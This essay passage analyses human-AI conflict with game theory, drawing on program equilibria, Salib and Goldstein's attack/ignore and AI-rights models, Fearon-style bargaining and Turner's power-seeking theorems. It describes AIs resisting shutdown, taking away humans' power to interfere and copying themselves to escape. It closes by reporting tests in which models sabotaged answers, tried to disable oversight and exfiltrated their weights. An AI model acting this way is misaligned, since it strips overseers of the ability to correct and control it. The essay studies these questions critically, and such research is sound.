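Game theorists answer these difficulties well by treating the choice of a program as the player's move. A program equilibrium is then a Nash equilibrium of the game in which people choose programs. The table gives each program's utility against each possible opponent in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Program submitted | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against Twin | Against Fan |
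|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twin | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fan | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If we leave out random choices, this game has two equilibria: both players submit Twin, or both submit "always defect". We can find them by looking for best responses, without asking how the people who submit the programs decide. The same approach works when each program's utility accounts for the computation it uses.

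The disagreement over Newcomb's problem disappears for anyone who has to install a program before the predictor examines it. Installing a program that takes one box raises the chance that the opaque box will contain the million, so even a causal decision theorist should install it. Oesterheld similarly notes that causal decision theory recommends that agents modify themselves to follow a slightly different theory.

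So the ordinary model works again, but it is now a model of the designers. It is neutral about how they decide, though it requires a full description of how their agents decide. It needs separate rows for Twin and Fan, although they have the same policy, and filling in those rows requires knowing what each program reads and how it responds.

Conitzer and Oesterheld say that this perspective "sidesteps the question of how the agent itself should learn or reason". It assumes instead that the designers are rational. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know how much using each machine would lower their payoffs, and that working out which machine is best doesn't lower them further. These assumptions are reasonable for a choice among four short programs, but less so for developers who train a neural network, since they choose the data and the rewards and can't pick the resulting program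 from a list.

The approach also does not determine which equilibrium to expect. Making programs readable adds cooperative equilibria to the prisoner's dilemma, but both players submitting programs that always defect is still an equilibrium.

### What a bargaining program has to specify

DiGiovanni wrote *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. The paper lists what one would need to know about two AI agents that divide a resource and can make commitments that humans cannot. Each agent eventually commits to a program that determines what it demands, what it will accept and what it will do if they fail to agree, such as starting a conflict or leaving the resource alone.

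In one of his examples, Alice's program demands the whole resource if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. If Bob's program gives in to any demand that it can't change, Alice gets everything. If Bob's program is a copy of Alice's, both accept only an equal division. If Bob has committed to taking 70% whatever happens, they fight. How much Alice and Bob each value the resource and fear a fight could be the same in all three cases.

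A modeller therefore has to specify what each program takes as input. A program might respond to whether the two sides' demands are compatible, whether a third party is watching, or whether the other program makes an unconditional commitment. The modeller also has to specify which commitments each agent can prove to the other, and when. An agent can choose its program in stages. It could first rule out accepting less than half, or hand the decision to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, and settle the details after learning more about its opponent.

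An agent's choice of what to learn also matters. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove to Bob that she will. Bob might rush to commit to a high demand, expecting her to adjust to it. She could refuse to learn about his commitments until she has made her own, so that he gains nothing by rushing. But Bob may do the same, and both may then commit to incompatible demands.

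DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither agent has private information. He doesn't assume that the agents maximise expected utility or reach a Nash equilibrium, because they may misjudge each other's commitments before they can verify them. Without a rule that selects an equilibrium, predicting whether the agents will agree or fight requires knowing their programs, the order in which they commit to them and what each agent knows at the time, as well as their preferences.

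## Conflict between humans and AI as a game

In DiGiovanni's examples, two agents could agree or fight depending on their programs, even if their preferences stayed the same. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) try to predict conflict between humans and AI from much less information. Their model has two players, "humans" and "AIs". Salib and Goldstein have in mind an AI that is roughly as capable as people, can carry out long plans and has goals its owners don't want it to have.

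Under current law, such an AI belongs to the company that made it, which is free to delete or retrain it. The company has a reason to do so if the AI shares only 40% of its goals and a replacement would share 80%. The AI has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve its goals once it stops running. In the model, each player either attacks or ignores the other. For humans, attacking means shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the AI. For the AI, it means permanently taking away humans' power to interfere. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'.

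| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI whatever humans do, so it is the AI's dominant strategy, and the same is true for humans. This is another prisoner's dilemma, because both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

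This result depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their size. The order rests on the assumptions that a successful attacker gains resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that it is better to strike than to be struck, and that two attacks destroy more than one. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible. If each side depended on the other so heavily that a successful attack earned it only 2,500, ignoring would be the best response to being ignored, and peace would be an equilibrium. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest such game to escape. That is a good reason to test remedies on it, but it isn't evidence that the real payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.

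### Rights and trade

One possible remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted. Suppose humans still make an obedient AI work mostly for them, but the law forces them to treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from fighting, so it now prefers to obey. Humans would get only 3,000 from ignoring the AI, so they prefer to exploit it, and neither side attacks.

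This remedy depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack earns 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the right no longer works. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves humans with less than 2,999, so they would rather ignore the AI. If they ignore it, the AI does best by attacking. The AI may also doubt that humans will respect a right that reduces their payoff so much.

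Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because the winner of a war would leave no court where the loser could sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that trades computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from every exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

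Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and suggest that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is true only if the players are very patient. If each exchange counts δ times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, trade is worth at most 3,000, however long it lasts. They also point out that, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, there must be no known last exchange.

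Trade also has to remain worthwhile for the AI. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and which is better than people at every task. If it is short of computer chips, it may still pay people to look after its servers, because people don't use up chips and it can spend its own computing time on primes. If it is short of energy, people compete with it for that energy, and it does better by taking the power stations. To know which case applies, we need to know what limits the AI's work, but not how it makes decisions.

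Even when trade pays, the new game has two equilibria, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Let C be what each side earns in total from trade, and q the probability it gives to the other side trading. If we treat the whole series as a single choice, trading is better when

qC > 1,000(1 − q) + 5,000q,

which means that q must be above 1,000/(C − 4,000). After 1,667 exchanges, C is only just above 5,000, and each side has to be 99.9% sure of the other. With 2,000 exchanges the figure is 50%, and with about 3,300 it is 17%. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be large enough for rational players to choose it. They add that granting the rights would help by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

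### How much reasoning the predictions need

When Salib and Goldstein say that AIs will have goals, they mean only that the AIs "will act in goal-seeking ways", which is a claim about choices. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or have moral status. But it does require AIs to be capable of strategic reasoning, which means predicting what others will decide and planning accordingly. This includes understanding other agents' beliefs, or theory of mind. In a standard test, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cabinet and leaves, and then somebody moves it to a blue one. A person with theory of mind expects Maxi to look in the green cabinet.

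The AI doesn't need theory of mind to make the best choice in the first game. Attacking is best whatever humans do, so an AI that always attacked would choose correctly even if it couldn't predict them at all. Reasoning would still make it more dangerous, because an AI that foresees a shutdown can copy itself to other computers first. Such foresight affects its chance of success, and so the payoffs, but the prediction that it attacks depends only on the payoffs and on the AI choosing the higher one.

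It's harder to say why we should expect the AI to choose the option with the higher payoff. Friedman's billiard player had practised, and the bakeries with bad habits had gone bankrupt. A war for control of the world would happen at most once, so no AI can have learnt from earlier wars which choice works better. It may have trained on strategy games or simulated conflicts, but we need a reason to think that what it learnt there will carry over. The most natural reason is that it has something that works as a preference for its goal and something that works as a belief about what a shutdown would do to it. That is the claim about states, although Salib and Goldstein officially need only a claim about behaviour.

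The trading game requires more, because the AI's best choice now depends on what it expects humans to do, which depends partly on what they expect from it. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, calls a system an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals. On this definition, too, theory of mind could be a matter of behaviour. But when he reviewed theory-of-mind tests in early 2025, he found that language models sometimes did better than people, though their results depended heavily on how researchers worded the questions. If an AI's expectations about humans vary with the wording of its instructions, the game's single probability q doesn't describe them well. Ward also thinks some AI systems may be able to reflect on their goals and change them, whereas the payoffs in the table are fixed.

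### Whether many copies are one player

Thousands of copies of an AI may be running at once. Salib and Goldstein argue that we can treat the copies as a single player if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Their approach follows standard models of war, which treat a country of millions of people as one player.

Identical code doesn't guarantee that copies of an AI share a goal or agree about the facts. Copies that all want to find prime numbers share a goal, but copies that each want to keep themselves running may compete for the same chips. Copies can also disagree about the facts, as copies of Mythos 5 did about the signs that a system was real. If an attack succeeds only when most copies join, each copy has to decide whether to count on the others, which may depend on whether it follows evidential or causal decision theory.

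"Humans" aren't a single player either. The company that shuts down an AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI retaliates. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, so the humans' payoffs in the table may not be those of the people who make the decision.

### Deals that both sides prefer to war

Most conflicts don't end in war, because the two sides would rather divide what they are fighting over than destroy part of it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard model of such bargaining, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Goldstein thinks the model covers a single powerful AI, a swarm of copies and an alliance of different AIs, because the structure of the agents matters less than the structure of the game.

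Suppose the AI would win a war with probability p, and war would destroy a share d of the resources and leave the rest to the winner. War is then worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humans. If p is 0.3 and d is 0.2, the AI expects 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of the resources, and humans expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. Any deal that gives the AI between 24% and 44%, and humans the rest, is better for both than war. The range is as wide as the share that war would destroy.

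The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources, the AI puts its chance of winning at 60%, and humans put theirs at 70%. The AI then wants at least 48% of the resources and humans want at least 56%, which adds up to 104%. At this level of destruction, no deal is possible if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

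Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially likely between humans and AI. Scores on tests of AI abilities don't translate into chances of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People also know little about how a trained network will approach a task, and networks often behave unexpectedly in new situations. This opacity needn't cause disagreement, since two equally ignorant sides could both settle on 50%. But humans and AIs may also interpret the same evidence differently, and either side can bluff more easily when the other knows little about it. Some people may believe that an AI can never be more than a tool. They would put humans' chances at 100% and offer the AI at most 20%, which it would refuse if it thought its own chances were better than one in four.

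Goldstein's remedies include research on how neural networks work internally and designing AIs that analyse data as humans do. The rules of the bargaining game stay the same, but whether a deal is possible depends on how each side arrives at its estimate of p. An outside observer who assumed that two rational players would agree about p would miss that disagreement about it can cause war.

### Promises about next year

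War can also break out when both sides agree about their chances. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance next year, and the two sides divide a pot of resources each year. A war now would destroy a fifth of both years' pots, and the winner would keep the rest. Humans expect 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 pots from attacking now. If they wait, they can expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 pots from a war next year, so the AI won't have to offer them much more than that to avoid one. Even if the AI gave them the whole pot this year, they would expect only about 1.08 pots in total, so they attack.

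Both sides could do better with a deal than a war. The AI expects only 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48 pots from a war now, so it would gain by giving humans all of this year's pot and 0.3 of next year's, and keeping the other 0.7. But next year it would be strong enough to break its promise. Goldstein thinks AI makes this problem worse because its abilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps. A bargain can also change the balance of power. For instance, an AI that agrees to an off switch is weaker in every later negotiation.

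If humans could inspect the AI's program and verify that it would hand over the 0.3 next year, they could accept the deal, much as programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein's view that neither side can credibly promise not to fight assumes that nobody can make such a check. That may well be right for large neural networks, since it may be impossible to prove much about them. An AI could also build a successor that ignores the promise. Humans have no readable program to offer in return, so the AI might still fear an attack from them. A table of payoffs doesn't include these facts about how the players decide.

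The players' similarity also matters. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people can often coordinate without communicating because they notice the same things. If several people each have to name a positive number and win a prize only if they all name the same one, they tend to choose 1. Any number they agreed on would have the same payoff, so payoffs can't explain the choice. Schelling thought countries keep wars limited in a similar way, by stopping at obvious lines such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein worries that humans and AIs may share few such lines, since an AI may have no cities or civilians. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, and designing them to be more like humans.

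### From optimal agents to trained ones

These models assume that an AI would resist being shut down whatever its goals were. The usual argument for this is instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate steps, such as continuing to run and gathering resources, help with almost any final goal. Critics have replied that people who argue this way are projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* with a theorem about optimal policies. A policy is optimal if it earns the most reward possible, regardless of what computes it.

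Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, somebody switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can stay for ever in either of two rooms. The robot's reward depends only on where it is, and the robot maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only its final place matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to being off, being in the first room and being in the second. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and going right is best in the other four. The same is true of any three different numbers.

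Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, at least half of the ways of rearranging any reward function make it optimal to avoid being shut down. They define an agent's power in a position roughly as the reward it could obtain from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose a robot can either be switched off or stay on and choose between two rooms, and the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. It can expect 1/2 if it is switched off, but 2/3 if it can choose the better room. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. Because this tendency comes from the layout of the environment, the result answers the objection that predicting it projects human instincts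 onto AI.

The theorem still holds only for most reward functions, not all, and developers don't pick one at random. An engineer could assign a reward of 3 to being off, and the theorem would not imply that this robot avoids being off. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The result also depends on patience, since a robot that cares only about its next step has no reason to keep its options open. It covers only reward functions that assign a number to each state, which excludes the twitching robot's utility function.

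*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theory to agents that aren't optimal. The argument requires an agent to be retargetable, meaning roughly that one can redirect its choices by changing a setting such as its reward function. A robot at the junction that always goes for the second-highest reward also goes right in four of the six arrangements, because being off ranks second in only two. A robot that goes left whatever the rewards are isn't retargetable, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The prediction therefore holds for many decision procedures, but not all.

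The same work strengthens the earlier theorem. In an environment with one way to be shut down and three other places to stay, at least three quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown, whereas the earlier bound was at least half. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), likewise starts with optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents, then moves on to learned policies.

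Turner and colleagues had warned in the original paper that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite environments whose state the agent can see. They noted that even superhuman trained agents are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expected the main conclusions to carry over. Ward cites later work by Turner to argue that a trained agent may not adopt its reward function as its goal. The shield-collecting agent in Monster Gridworld also illustrates this. A correct theorem about most reward functions therefore does not establish which goals training tends to produce.

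Tests of trained models provide more direct evidence. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, or copied what they took to be their own weights to another server. In at least some of these tests, the model's goal came from its instructions, so the tests show that a trained model can infer that being replaced would interfere with a goal and act on it, but not how often training produces such goals without such instructions.
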